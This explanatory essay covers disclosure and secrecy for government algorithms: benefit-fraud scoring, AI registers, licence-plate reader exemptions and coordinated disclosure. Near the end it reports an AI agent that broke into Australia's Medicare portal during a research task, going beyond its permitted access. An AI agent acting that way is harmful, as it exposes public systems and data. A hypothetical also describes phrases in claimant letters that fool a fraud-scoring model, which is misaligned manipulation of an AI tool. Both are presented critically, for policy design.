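DWP has not become consistently more open. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the answer that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to staff for review, but the answer included none of the rates that DWP had published a year earlier. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Mistakes in that model could affect people's regular income, not only a first advance.

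### What a claimant must still be told

A claimant can't learn from figures for whole groups what happened in her own case. She may want to know why the agency cut her benefit and why it picked her for a check. Courts have protected the right to the first explanation more firmly, but three rulings show limits on secrecy about both.

Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The software company, SAS, kept the code and calculations as trade secrets, so even the district could not check a score. Teachers sued, arguing that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a public job. In 2017 a federal judge rejected some of their other claims but let this one go to trial, because a teacher who could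 not recalculate a score had no real way to find a mistake in it. The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, but he wrote that if secret scores make a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using them. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not verify.

In the Dutch SyRI case, described earlier, the state kept its risk model secret to stop fraudsters from avoiding detection. A court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020, and the government did not appeal. One of the court's concerns was that people can't defend themselves against a risk report they don't know about. A law that required the government to notify people and let an independent body check the model might have survived.

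In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a private company's automated credit check in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after the check. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran it, cited trade secrets and would not fully explain it. The court held that EU data protection law gave her a right to know how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

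This is a sensible way to resolve such disputes, but it would not help most people whom DWP scores. The right applies to decisions that software makes without real human involvement, or to scores that someone else relies on heavily, and DWP says its staff always decide. New rulings of the EU court also no longer bind British courts. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exemption written for systems like this one. A government department need not tell people how its system for detecting false claims on public money has classified them, if doing so would stop the system from working effectively. A claimant's caseworker can't tell her whether the model picked her either, because of the rule against telling staff which requests it flagged.

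The effect of secrecy depends on whether the agency uses the score as evidence. In Houston, the score was the evidence against the teacher, so she couldn't contest it without knowing how it worked. In a benefits office, the score usually only starts an investigation, and the claimant can dispute the investigator's findings without knowing her score. But she can't tell from her own case whether the tool selects people unfairly. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 50 broke the rules. If the city checks 200 people at random from one group and 100 from the other, it will catch about ten rule-breakers in the first and five in the second. All 15 can receive accurate letters about what they did, but they can't learn from those letters that the city checked one group at twice the rate of the other. Claimants therefore need published error rates and checking rates by group, as well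 as individual reasons.

### A notice for the example city

The example city is in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must give people detailed reasons and a chance to be heard before stopping their welfare payments. The woman who asked why the city had picked her should have received a notice before the city cut her benefit. The draft notice below, which uses invented facts, gives the evidence against her in full because she can't answer it otherwise. The evidence includes an employer's payments into her bank account. Listing them doesn't reveal the two secret deposit inputs, since any investigator who read her bank statement would see the payments.

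Staff can explain why the tool selected her by changing one fact in her file at a time and rerunning the model, which gives the kind of answer the EU court suggested. They should tell her about facts that an honest person would want to correct, such as missing payslips. The paragraph about withheld factors should be identical in every notice, whether or not those factors affected the claimant, so that fraudsters can't compare letters to work out what triggers a flag. The notice also leaves out the score and the cut-off. The city has already released its rule of referring the top tenth, but a city that keeps its threshold secret could use the same wording.

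> **We plan to reduce your benefit on July 1**
>
> May 20
>
> **What will change.** Your monthly benefit will go down from $640 to $430. You can challenge this decision.
>
> **Why.** Your bank statements show payments of $420 from Harlow Cleaning on March 3, April 2 and May 4. You had not reported this income. We believe it is wages. Under the benefit rules, each dollar of monthly wages reduces your benefit by 50 cents, so $420 reduces it by $210. We have enclosed the statements and the rule.
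>
> **Who decided.** A caseworker, Dana Ortiz, read your file and made this decision.
>
> **Why we checked your claim.** A computer program helps us choose which claims to check. It chose yours. This does not mean you did anything wrong, and we did not use your score as evidence. The main reason was that two payslips from your last job were missing from your file. With those payslips, the program would probably not have chosen your claim. Please send them if you can.
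>
> **What we have not told you.** We keep some of the program's factors secret because people could use them to hide income. They may or may not have affected your score. If you ask for a hearing, the hearing officer can see your score and all the factors, and can check whether we used the right information about you.
>
> **If you disagree.** You can tell us if the money was not wages, if the amounts are wrong, or if anything else in your file is wrong. You can send documents, bring a witness or question the caseworker at a hearing. Someone who has not worked on your case will decide.
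>
> **Deadlines.** If you ask for a hearing by June 30, your benefit will stay at $640 until we decide. If you lose, you may have to repay the difference. The last day to ask is August 18.
>
> **Get help.** You can call the number at the top of this letter to ask for a hearing, an interpreter or a copy of your file. We can also give you the number of a free legal aid office. Our website shows how often the program is wrong, including for different groups of people.

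## Publishing a register of AI systems when some entries are secret

The example city notifies a claimant about the scoring program only after the program has picked her. A public register, a published list of the AI systems a government uses, lets people find out sooner. It also helps them write better requests, because they can't ask for a tool's error rates if they don't know the tool exists.

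Few governments require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025 and found such a requirement in only 18 percent. Some of those countries may still lack a full register, because a rule doesn't guarantee one. Across all the kinds of AI policy in the index, there was evidence that governments were carrying out their policies in only 55 percent of cases.

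### Which systems five registers cover

A government that sets up a register has to decide which systems to list, what to say about each one, who may withhold an entry and whether to count the entries it withholds. The table compares five schemes by which systems they list and who may withhold an entry.

| Register | Basis | Systems it should list | What the public doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
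| US federal inventory | Budget-office memorandum | Each agency's uses of AI, updated yearly | Defense Department and intelligence agencies; national security systems; uses that other law keeps secret |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government policy, mandatory for departments | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | Anything that a freedom of information exemption would cover |
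| Dutch Algorithm Register | Began as a voluntary scheme | High-risk AI and other algorithms with a large effect on people | Details that open-government law would protect |
| Canadian AI register | Government commitment | Federal AI systems, including staff tools and projects still in development | Details that departments leave vague or blank |
| EU database | AI Act | High-risk systems, and some that their suppliers consider low-risk | Police, migration and border systems; critical infrastructure; defence and national security |

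The US scheme is based on memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards, such as testing before use, for a particular "high-impact" system. Unlike a system covered by the exclusions in the table, a system with a waiver still belongs in the public inventory, and readers should be able to learn that it is running without the usual safeguard.

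Britain lets departments leave out of the register any information they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, as DWP explained in a case described in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025). The rule is simple to apply because officials need only one set of exemptions. But any weakness in those exemptions also affects the register, as DWP's entry for its advances model shows.

The people who approve a British entry also have reasons to keep it short. Government guidance requires clearance from at least the team that runs the tool, the senior official responsible for it and the press office. A minister may have to approve entries for high-profile tools. These people should check an entry for mistakes, but it is better to let someone who isn't responsible for the tool's success, such as a city attorney, decide what to withhold.

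### The EU's non-public section

The AI Act bases the decision on subject area instead of leaving it to officials. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the current law, under which a supplier must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service, and a public authority must register its own use of the system. High-risk uses include many decisions about jobs, public benefits and policing.

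Most entries in the EU database will be public, according to the European Commission's page *Article 71*. But high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security.

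The non-public section works like a categorical exemption. A tool that helps officials examine asylum applications goes into it even if nobody could do harm by knowing that the tool exists. This saves officials from arguing over each entry and prevents a police force from accidentally publishing something dangerous. But an asylum seeker can't find the tool in the database, and she may have as much at stake as someone who claims benefits.

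The non-public entries are also shorter than the public ones. For a benefits system, the supplier must describe how the system works and what data it uses, and the authority must summarise its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The entry for a police system includes none of this. The authorities with access to the secure section can therefore read less there about a police system than the public can read about a benefits system, although they can use other powers to obtain documents.

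A single database that explained how every European police force's AI works would attract spies, which is a reasonable argument for keeping entries short. The argument is much stronger for leaving out a system's operating logic than for leaving out a summary of its effects on people's rights.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and when registration begins

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment shortened one kind of register entry and delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

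The shorter entry is for a system that has a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses but that its supplier has concluded poses no significant risk. For example, the system might only sort incoming documents for a caseworker. The supplier must still register the system and state which of the Act's conditions for this exception the system meets. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supplier no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. It must keep its full assessment on file, which national authorities can request.

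The list of countries is a small loss, but the supplier's summary of its reasons mattered more. An outsider who knew how an office used the system could have compared that use with the summary and noticed a false claim. Now the outsider can see only which condition the supplier relies on, and has to persuade an authority to ask for the rest.

Registration will probably start in practice on December 2, 2027, although the final text gives no separate date for it. The text postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems until that date for the uses on the list. The article on registration is in a different section of the chapter, so the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, appears to apply to it. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so suppliers will have little to register before those rules apply. Henning (2026) reported in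 *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the database isn't ready either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives December 2, 2027, as the date for the rules on listed uses.

If a public authority is already using a system when the rules start, the supplier and the authority have longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. A European benefits office that began using a scoring model in November 2027 could perhaps keep it out of the database for more than two and a half years.

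### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organisations. They counted details such as who built each system and who uses it, then coded what the descriptions disclosed about the software, the office around it and staff judgement. One researcher did the first coding and discussed it with the other three, but they did not calculate how often they agreed, so their counts are firmer evidence than their readings of the text. They did not test any of the systems.

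They found that 86.3 percent of the systems are for government employees. Many are chatbots, translators and search tools. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. The descriptions often say the system will speed up work, but they rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results, and many don't mention that the system could be wrong.

These gaps matter most for tools that single people out. Canada's border agency lists Fuzzy Search, which ranks possible matches across its records and flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet the entry has almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller who reads it can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must stop her. Publishing that rule would hardly help a smuggler, who has to assume that a flag leads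 to a search.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, also searched the register for Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used since 2018 to summarise visa applications, and did not find it by name. According to the paper, the department maintains that Chinook is built on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. That may explain its absence, although the register could also describe it under another name.

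A narrow definition of AI can hide a tool more completely than any security exemption, because no official has to give a reason for leaving it out. The Dutch register avoids part of this problem by covering algorithms as well as AI, so the Dutch student-grant profile would belong in it even though it involved no machine learning. A city could ask its departments a plainer question, such as "Does any software help you choose people or make decisions about them?"

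Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and most of them don't appear in the register. Some may have no AI, while others may have failed to report it. A government can easily remove this doubt by requiring every department to submit a return, even if the answer is "none".

### The list DWP would not release

A register can also be empty because officials are slow to fill it. The British government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for all departments on February 6, 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions published its first record more than a year later, on February 10, 2025, for a tool connected with online medical matching for a sickness benefit.

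Twelve days before that, someone had asked DWP for a list of all the AI tools it planned to register, the timetable, and any assessment of why it had not complied with the standard and what the consequences would be. DWP had no documents on the last two points. It had the list but refused to release it, citing an exemption for information that a public body already intends to publish. It wanted to choose when to publish, once it was confident that the information was clear and not misleading. It did not argue that the names would help fraudsters or hackers.

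The Information Commissioner ruled against DWP in September 2025 and gave it 30 days to release the names it had not already published. The exemption DWP relied on applies only if the delay is reasonable. DWP had no publication date, and some of the tools were already in use or close to going out to tender. The Commissioner accepted that a full record needs careful checking, but the requester had asked only for a list of names. An indefinite wait for those names was not fair to the people affected.

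The Commissioner was enforcing freedom of information law, not the transparency standard. If nobody had asked for the list, DWP could have kept delaying without breaking that law. A register therefore needs a deadline for new entries and someone who checks that departments meet it. It is also sensible to publish a system's name and purpose on the day staff start using it, then add the details once officials have checked them.

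### Whether a register helps attackers

Some officials object that publishing a list of AI systems gives attackers a list of targets. A single entry seldom helps an intruder much, but the whole register might, because it combines facts from hundreds of offices. If the register names suppliers and versions, a hacker who discovers a flaw in one supplier's product can search for every office that might be vulnerable.

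The risk of helping hackers is a good reason to leave out version numbers and server details, but it doesn't justify hiding whole systems. A hacker can often find the supplier in published contracts, and some suppliers' names reveal very little. Microsoft accounts for 46 systems in the Canadian register, and any hacker would already guess that a government uses its software.

Register entries for security tools need more care. The Canadian register's entry for the Canadian Grain Commission names Darktrace, a commercial product, but gives little information about its data or users. Das and colleagues accept that such vagueness may be deliberate. If so, the commission may have withheld the wrong facts. An intruder who knows which product guards a network can practise evading it. Citizens mostly need to know whether the tool monitors people and what it does with their data. The public entry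 could include that information and leave the product's name for a restricted version.

Canada also publishes entries for border risk scoring and airport screening, the kinds of systems that the EU keeps out of public view. This shows that one government with serious security concerns was willing to acknowledge these systems. It doesn't prove that publication is harmless, since a government might never learn that a smuggler had read its register.

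### Whether registers become paperwork

Another objection is that officials will fill in the form and change nothing. Das and colleagues warn that registers may turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They cite a separate study of 303 automated government tools in Canada, which found public impact assessments for only 4 percent. When an entry gives "improved efficiency" as a tool's expected benefit, readers learn little more than that the tool exists.

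The objection is largely right about entries that contain only description. An official can write "staff receive appropriate training" without checking whether anyone did. It is harder to enter how many people a tool flagged last year, and how many it flagged wrongly, unless somebody has counted. If nobody has, a blank box is still useful because the council can see what to ask about.

But even a poor register saves people from guessing. The woman in the example city could name the documents she wanted because she already knew about the tool. With a register, a resident whom the city has never flagged could find the tool and ask for the same documents.

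Keeping a register need not be much work for a small town. Staff can copy most of an entry from the contract and test reports, and they don't need an entry for a tool that only checks spelling. The British test is a reasonable way to decide which tools need one. It covers tools that significantly affect decisions about the public or deal with the public directly.

### One entry in two versions

The example city decides to publish a register and writes two versions of the entry for its fraud-scoring tool. Officials with permission see both columns below, and everyone else sees only the public column. All the figures are invented.

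| Field | Public version | Added in the restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | Entry 7; in use | Nothing |
| Purpose | Helps benefits staff choose which claims to check for mistakes and fraud | Nothing |
| Supplier and price | Supplier's name; total price of the one-year contract | Itemised rates that the supplier keeps private |
| How staff use it | Staff refer the tenth of claimants with the highest scores; a caseworker decides each case | Investigators' methods for checking hidden income |
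| Inputs | Every input except two, which describe patterns of bank deposits | A single cash deposit above $1,500; total deposits that rise by half within three months |
| Results last year | 1,000 people referred, 410 confirmed. Women: 520 referred, 198 confirmed. Men: 480 referred, 212 confirmed | Nothing |
| Documents | Links to the contract, impact assessment, test results and released part of the security report | Where to find the full copies |
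| Security | Tested this year; one serious finding, S-1; supplier must repair it within 30 days of renewal | S-1 affects the page where claimants upload documents; details in the security annex |
| Withheld information | Itemised rates, investigators' methods, two inputs and details of S-1, with the legal ground for each; approved by the city attorney; date of next review | The attorney's full reasons; names of people with access |
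| Contact | Benefits office, for questions and corrections | Security officer |

The city publishes its results as counts so that readers can do their own calculations. The tool wrongly flagged 322 of the 520 women it referred (62 percent) and 268 of the 480 men (56 percent). A resident could reasonably ask the council why the rates differ, and the city itself would have struggled to notice the difference if the form had required only an "accuracy" figure.

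The restricted version names the page with the flaw but leaves the steps for exploiting it in the security annex. If the city copied the steps for every unrepaired flaw into one register, anyone who broke into it would have instructions for attacking every affected system. The objection that a register gives attackers a list of targets is therefore stronger against a carelessly written restricted register than against a public one.

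The city's restricted version contains everything in the public version and more, so a reviewer with access can compare the two and see exactly what the city has withheld from its residents. In the EU's non-public section, by contrast, a hidden entry contains less information than a public one.

### Counting the entries that nobody can read

Some systems may need complete secrecy for a while. If the city's police use software to find people in a hidden criminal network, even a vague entry might warn the suspects. The city can still publish how many such entries it has. Suppose its register changes like this:

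| Entries | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public in full | 18 | 16 |
| Public with some fields withheld | 4 | 5 |
| Withheld completely | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 26 |

The city has three more AI systems in 2027 than in 2026, and the number of completely secret ones has risen from one to five. Without the last two rows, residents would see 22 entries in 2026 and 21 in 2027, and might think the city was using slightly less AI. A councillor who knows the secret count has risen can ask who approved the new secret entries and on what grounds, without asking in public what the systems do.

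Serial numbers make it harder to misstate how many entries are secret. If the city gives every system a number when staff start using it and never reuses one, a number missing from the public register shows that a withheld entry exists. For each gap, the city can publish the legal ground for withholding the entry and the office that approved it.

A count of secret entries can occasionally reveal something about them. If the police department's count rises from zero to one in the month after a supplier visits, a reporter might guess what the department bought. The city can reduce this risk by publishing one figure for all departments once a year and assigning serial numbers from a single citywide sequence. An intelligence agency might reasonably object to publishing even that much, but a benefits office probably could not.

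In 2024, the US budget office told agencies to publish totals for AI uses that they couldn't list individually, in a memorandum that M-25-21 later replaced. The EU could also publish a count for the non-public section of its register, but the article on registration doesn't require the Commission to do so.

Once the city has published the number of entries it withheld, it can no longer credibly refuse to confirm that it has secret systems. A requester can ask for "the five entries withheld in 2027", and the city must then find an exemption for each one or release it. The requester can't check that the count is correct, so a reviewer who is allowed to read the restricted entries has to do it.

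## Limiting secrecy in scope and time

A city that withholds part of a register entry must cite an exemption, and the exemption's wording determines how much the city can withhold. A badly drafted exemption covers harmless facts along with dangerous ones. In *Chapman*, for example, an Illinois exemption for file layouts covered the column names of a parking-ticket database. A badly drafted exemption may also stay in force after the danger has passed. Several states have recently written exemptions for automated license plate readers, and because the technology is much the same everywhere, the effects of the different wordings are easy to compare.

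A plate reader is a roadside camera with software that turns each picture of a passing vehicle into searchable data. Officers can search by plate number, make, colour or bumper sticker. More than 5,000 law-enforcement agencies use systems from one supplier, Flock Safety, which stores the data for 30 days by default.

### Conflicting rulings in Washington State

In spring 2025 Jose Rodriguez, an Oregon resident, asked a number of Washington cities for short stretches of footage from their Flock cameras. Most complied, according to Yona's *Watching Along With Big Brother*. Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley instead asked the Skagit County Superior Court to declare that the images were not public records until an officer downloaded them from Flock's servers.

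Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled against the cities on November 6, 2025. They had paid for the cameras, and the images served a governmental purpose. Sedro-Woolley's contract also said the city owned the footage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that a ruling for the cities would have let police keep any surveillance data from the public by storing it with a company. A city could have tried the same argument for a scoring tool that runs on its supplier's computers.

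Rodriguez won the case but did not get the images, because the cities had let the system erase them while their lawyers considered his request. An agency that receives a request for short-lived data should copy the data before considering whether to release it.

HeraldNet's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) reports that a Pierce County judge reached the opposite result in December, holding that images an agency had not kept were "transitory" and exempt. On February 24, 2026, Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County ruled for Rodriguez in a case brought by the city of Everett. Everett's lawyer had argued that the images would help people evade the cameras by showing where they were, and that a stalker could use the images to learn a victim's daily routine. Wilson asked why the city could invade everybody's privacy while nobody else had access. That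 is a fair criticism of the cameras, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a stalker using the images.

Everett paused its cameras the next day because of the records question, according to HeraldNet's *Automated license plate reader bill heads to governor's desk* (2026). Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley had also switched theirs off, though EFF says this happened during the lawsuit and Yona says it happened after the ruling. Redmond, by contrast, had suspended its cameras three days before the Skagit ruling over residents' concerns about safety and privacy. The council ended the contract in July 2026, and Flock had removed all 24 cameras by November, according to KIRO 7's *Redmond removes all Flock license plate reader cameras, citing privacy concerns* (2026).

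### What Washington's law closes and what it leaves open

The Washington State Legislature then decided the question itself with *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which took effect on March 30 and exempts "all data collected by" plate readers from the public-records law, including the picture, plate number, time and place. The only exception is for genuine research that identifies nobody, which may not help journalists. MRSC's *Closing the Blinds*, by a lawyer at a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments, concludes that the exemption also applies to requests made before the law passed. Everett settled its records case for $25,000 in June, as Peterson (2026) reports in *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K*.

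The exemption is limited because the law treats the log of searches as a separate kind of record, called "audit trail data". Agencies must keep this log for two years, and it must show who searched, when, what they searched for and why, with the case number. The law does not expressly make the log public, which leaves some doubt about its status. But it requires agencies to partly redact plate numbers and other unique identifiers "in any public disclosure", which implies that they will disclose the rest. The bill's sponsor, Senator Trudeau, told The Urbanist that the log data would still be available.

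| Record | Position under the Washington law |
|---|---|
| Images, plate numbers, times and places | Exempt, except for research that identifies nobody |
| Search logs | Apparently open, with identifiers partly redacted |
| Yearly totals of plates read, searches and alerts | Agencies must publish them |
| Names of other government bodies that got access | Agencies must publish them |
| Camera locations | Agencies must publish them |
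| Emails that alert an officer to a match | Probably open once the agency removes the plate data, in MRSC's view |
| An officer's own written account of what the system showed | Unclear |
| How often the cameras misread a plate | No duty to count or publish |
| Images of the requester's own car | Exempt |

The duty to publish camera locations is surprising, since Everett had argued in court that revealing them would help people evade the cameras. Legislators evidently didn't think that danger was serious enough to justify secrecy. The first annual reports are due by December 2027.

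Agencies could add the missing error rate with little extra work by counting how often officers' checks of license plate reader alerts fail. Under the law, an alert alone is not enough reason to stop a car. An officer without other grounds for suspicion must first check by eye that the plate matches the image and confirm that the number is in a database.

The penalties also encourage secrecy. Anyone who willfully shares plate data or log data in violation of the law commits a gross misdemeanor, but the law has no penalty for withholding too much. A clerk who isn't sure whether an alert email is exempt therefore has a personal reason to withhold it.

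The exemption has no end date. The exemption seems to have reassured Sedro-Woolley and Everett, which both registered their camera systems with the Washington State Office of the Attorney General in July 2026. Agencies must register before they may use their cameras.

### Location data and search logs

The case for withholding the raw plate-reader data is strong. A few weeks of sightings can show where someone works, worships and sleeps. The Association of Washington Cities' *A busy, nontraditional year for open government legislation* (2026) says cities worried that stalkers or federal immigration officers could obtain the data with a records request. Immigration officers could then get around state limits on what police may share with them. Even EFF, which opposes plate readers, says it would be worse still if police handed the data to people's bosses and former friends.

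EFF suggests releasing the times and places of license plate scans without the plate numbers. That would protect drivers' privacy on a busy road, but on a quiet street at five in the morning, the time and place may be enough to identify the one neighbour who leaves for work then. An agency could release hourly totals instead for a camera on a street like that.

People have a better claim to data about their own cars, though an abusive husband could use a right to that data to find out where his wife had driven. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) deals with this by requiring a sworn statement. Every owner, and everyone who drives the car for more than 10 percent of its trips, must sign the request, and none of them may be under a protection order involving another. The procedure is cumbersome, but it shows that a legislature can protect people who share a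 car without refusing every owner's request.

Search logs are a different matter, because they record what officials did. Records requests have exposed several misuses of plate readers, mostly through logs and sharing records:

- A sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. Flock said the office was looking for a missing person. Documents that EFF obtained show it was investigating a fetal death at the request of her abusive former partner.
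- Police departments ran searches for federal immigration officers, as the news site 404 Media first reported in May 2025, according to The Urbanist.
- The US Border Patrol had access to the data of at least ten Washington police departments that had not explicitly authorised it, the University of Washington found that October.

After these reports, Everett turned off a setting that had let any agency search its cameras. Nobody needed pictures of ordinary drivers to discover what the reports described. Such pictures do have some value to the public, because Rodriguez learned from other cities' footage that the cameras recorded every passing car and, by Yona's account, drivers' faces. But a city could show that with a few staged pictures of its own vehicles.

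A log can still do harm if it reveals to a suspect or his employer that police are watching him. EFF would release the purpose of each search but black out any license plate number. In a small town with one open murder case, the agency might also have to delay releasing the entry until officers make an arrest.

### Narrower and wider exemptions elsewhere

Oregon passed its law a day after Washington's. It too exempts the plate data, but it requires suppliers to audit the system monthly and quarterly and makes those audits public with personal details removed. Jefferson Public Radio's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026) says the audits must include the number of vehicles captured, what officers searched for and why, and which outside agencies they ran searches for. Oregonians should therefore see figures much sooner than people in Washington. The weakness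 is that the supplier audits its own product and might be slow to report a mistake like the one in Eugene, where local authorities confirmed that someone had turned on a camera without the city's consent.

Ky Fireside, who served on an Oregon working group about the cameras, said the public had used records requests and published data to find every misuse the group knew of. Officials sometimes find misuse too. An audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock's system was giving federal border officers access in violation of state law, but that audit came from outside the police departments that used the cameras.

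Virginia's exemption is much wider. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* exempts both the plate data and the audit trail. Agencies must post annual reports with the number of searches, the race and age of drivers they stopped, and the number of "identified instances" of unauthorised use. If nobody in the department notices that an officer has been tracking a former girlfriend, the report won't count it, and a reporter can't check the log. Two Virginia legislators want to change this in the session that starts in January 2027, according to *Some Virginia lawmakers want more transparency for data* (Pope, 2026). If Texas had had the same rule, the purpose of the Johnson County search might never have become public.

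Other states word their exemptions so broadly that they also cover statistics about plate-reader data, such as an error rate or the number of plates scanned last year. Georgia exempts data "captured by or derived from" plate readers, and Illinois exempts both the data its state police gather and information "created from the analysis" of it. Connecticut legislators were considering similar wording for all state and local agencies in the spring of 2026. Washington's phrase, "collected by", is safer because it doesn't cover a total that a clerk calculates. The ACLU's bill also uses "derived", but it expressly makes redacted search logs public and requires annual totals.

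Georgia also made it a misdemeanor to knowingly request police license plate data for any purpose other than law enforcement. An ordinary exemption is a much better way for requesters to learn the limit, because someone who makes a mistaken request is refused and can try again.

### Keeping a flaw secret until a deadline

Location data may stay sensitive for years, but a security flaw is dangerous only until someone repairs it. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and agrees to keep quiet while the supplier repairs it. The researcher publishes the details after the repair or when a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a supplier could leave the flaw open indefinitely and let its customers think they were safe.

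Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made it common to give suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. If the supplier meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days so that people can install the fix. In 2025 the team began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected product and the deadline but gives no technical details. The example city's council did much the same when it acknowledged the finding S-1 in public but kept the location secret.

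A city should not copy the deadline exactly, though. Researchers publish at the deadline to pressure a supplier, but if the example city published the steps for exploiting S-1 while the flaw was still open, someone could use them to copy claimants' files. The city can create the same pressure by switching off the upload page at the deadline or requiring a public council vote on any extension.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired works less well for AI models, because some of their flaws have no complete repair. A programmer can close a hole in a web page by changing a few lines of code, but a model's mistakes come from patterns spread across everything it has learned. If the supplier retrains the model to ignore one misleading phrase, a slightly different phrase may still work. Some flaws could therefore stay secret permanently under this practice.

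Suppose the city's tool reads letters that claimants upload, and testers find phrases that lower the fraud score. They try 200 letters, and 60 of them fool the model (30 percent). After the supplier retrains it, 12 do (6 percent). The city could handle the finding in this order:

1. Tell the supplier, and have it privately warn other cities that use the same model.
2. Add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a caseworker who reads the letters in a random sample of low-scoring cases.
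3. Publish both success rates and the safeguard by a fixed date, but withhold the phrases that still work.
4. Test again every six months, and release phrases that have stopped working.

The council and the public can then judge whether 6 percent is acceptable. If it isn't, the city should stop using the model to read letters, because secrecy will not protect it for long when an AI tool can try thousands of phrases. For a model that controls the chemicals at a water plant, 6 percent would be far too high, and the city should take that control away from the model before deciding what to publish.

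### The Medicare portal breach

Coordinated disclosure starts with telling whoever can fix the flaw. In 2026, OpenAI took weeks to do that after one of its AI agents broke into an Australian government website.

On June 19, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the safeguards its public models usually have. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It failed to get private data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. But the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, so someone else could perhaps have used the same vulnerability to do more damage.

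Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November at a senator's request.

| Stage | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
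| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear of it | September 10 to about September 19 | 9 days |
| The public knows | By September 24 | About 5 days |

The email went to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, so nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

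Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded to Australian lawmakers on October 6 that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A company has some reason to check its facts before alarming a government, but only Services Australia could fix the flaw, and keeping it secret from the agency protected nobody.

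European data protection law has a better rule for breaches of personal data. An organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, and can send the details later. If a similar rule had covered this breach, OpenAI would have had to write by August 15, which was 26 days before it did. The rule would not have shortened the first delay, because the 72 hours start only when the organisation learns of the breach.

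The public can reasonably wait a little longer than the agency to be told. Officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and an announcement before the vulnerability was fixed could have attracted more intruders. That reason for secrecy no longer applies once the vulnerability is fixed. A public body therefore needs two deadlines, a very short one for telling whoever can repair the system and a longer one for telling everyone else.

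### Exemptions that expire

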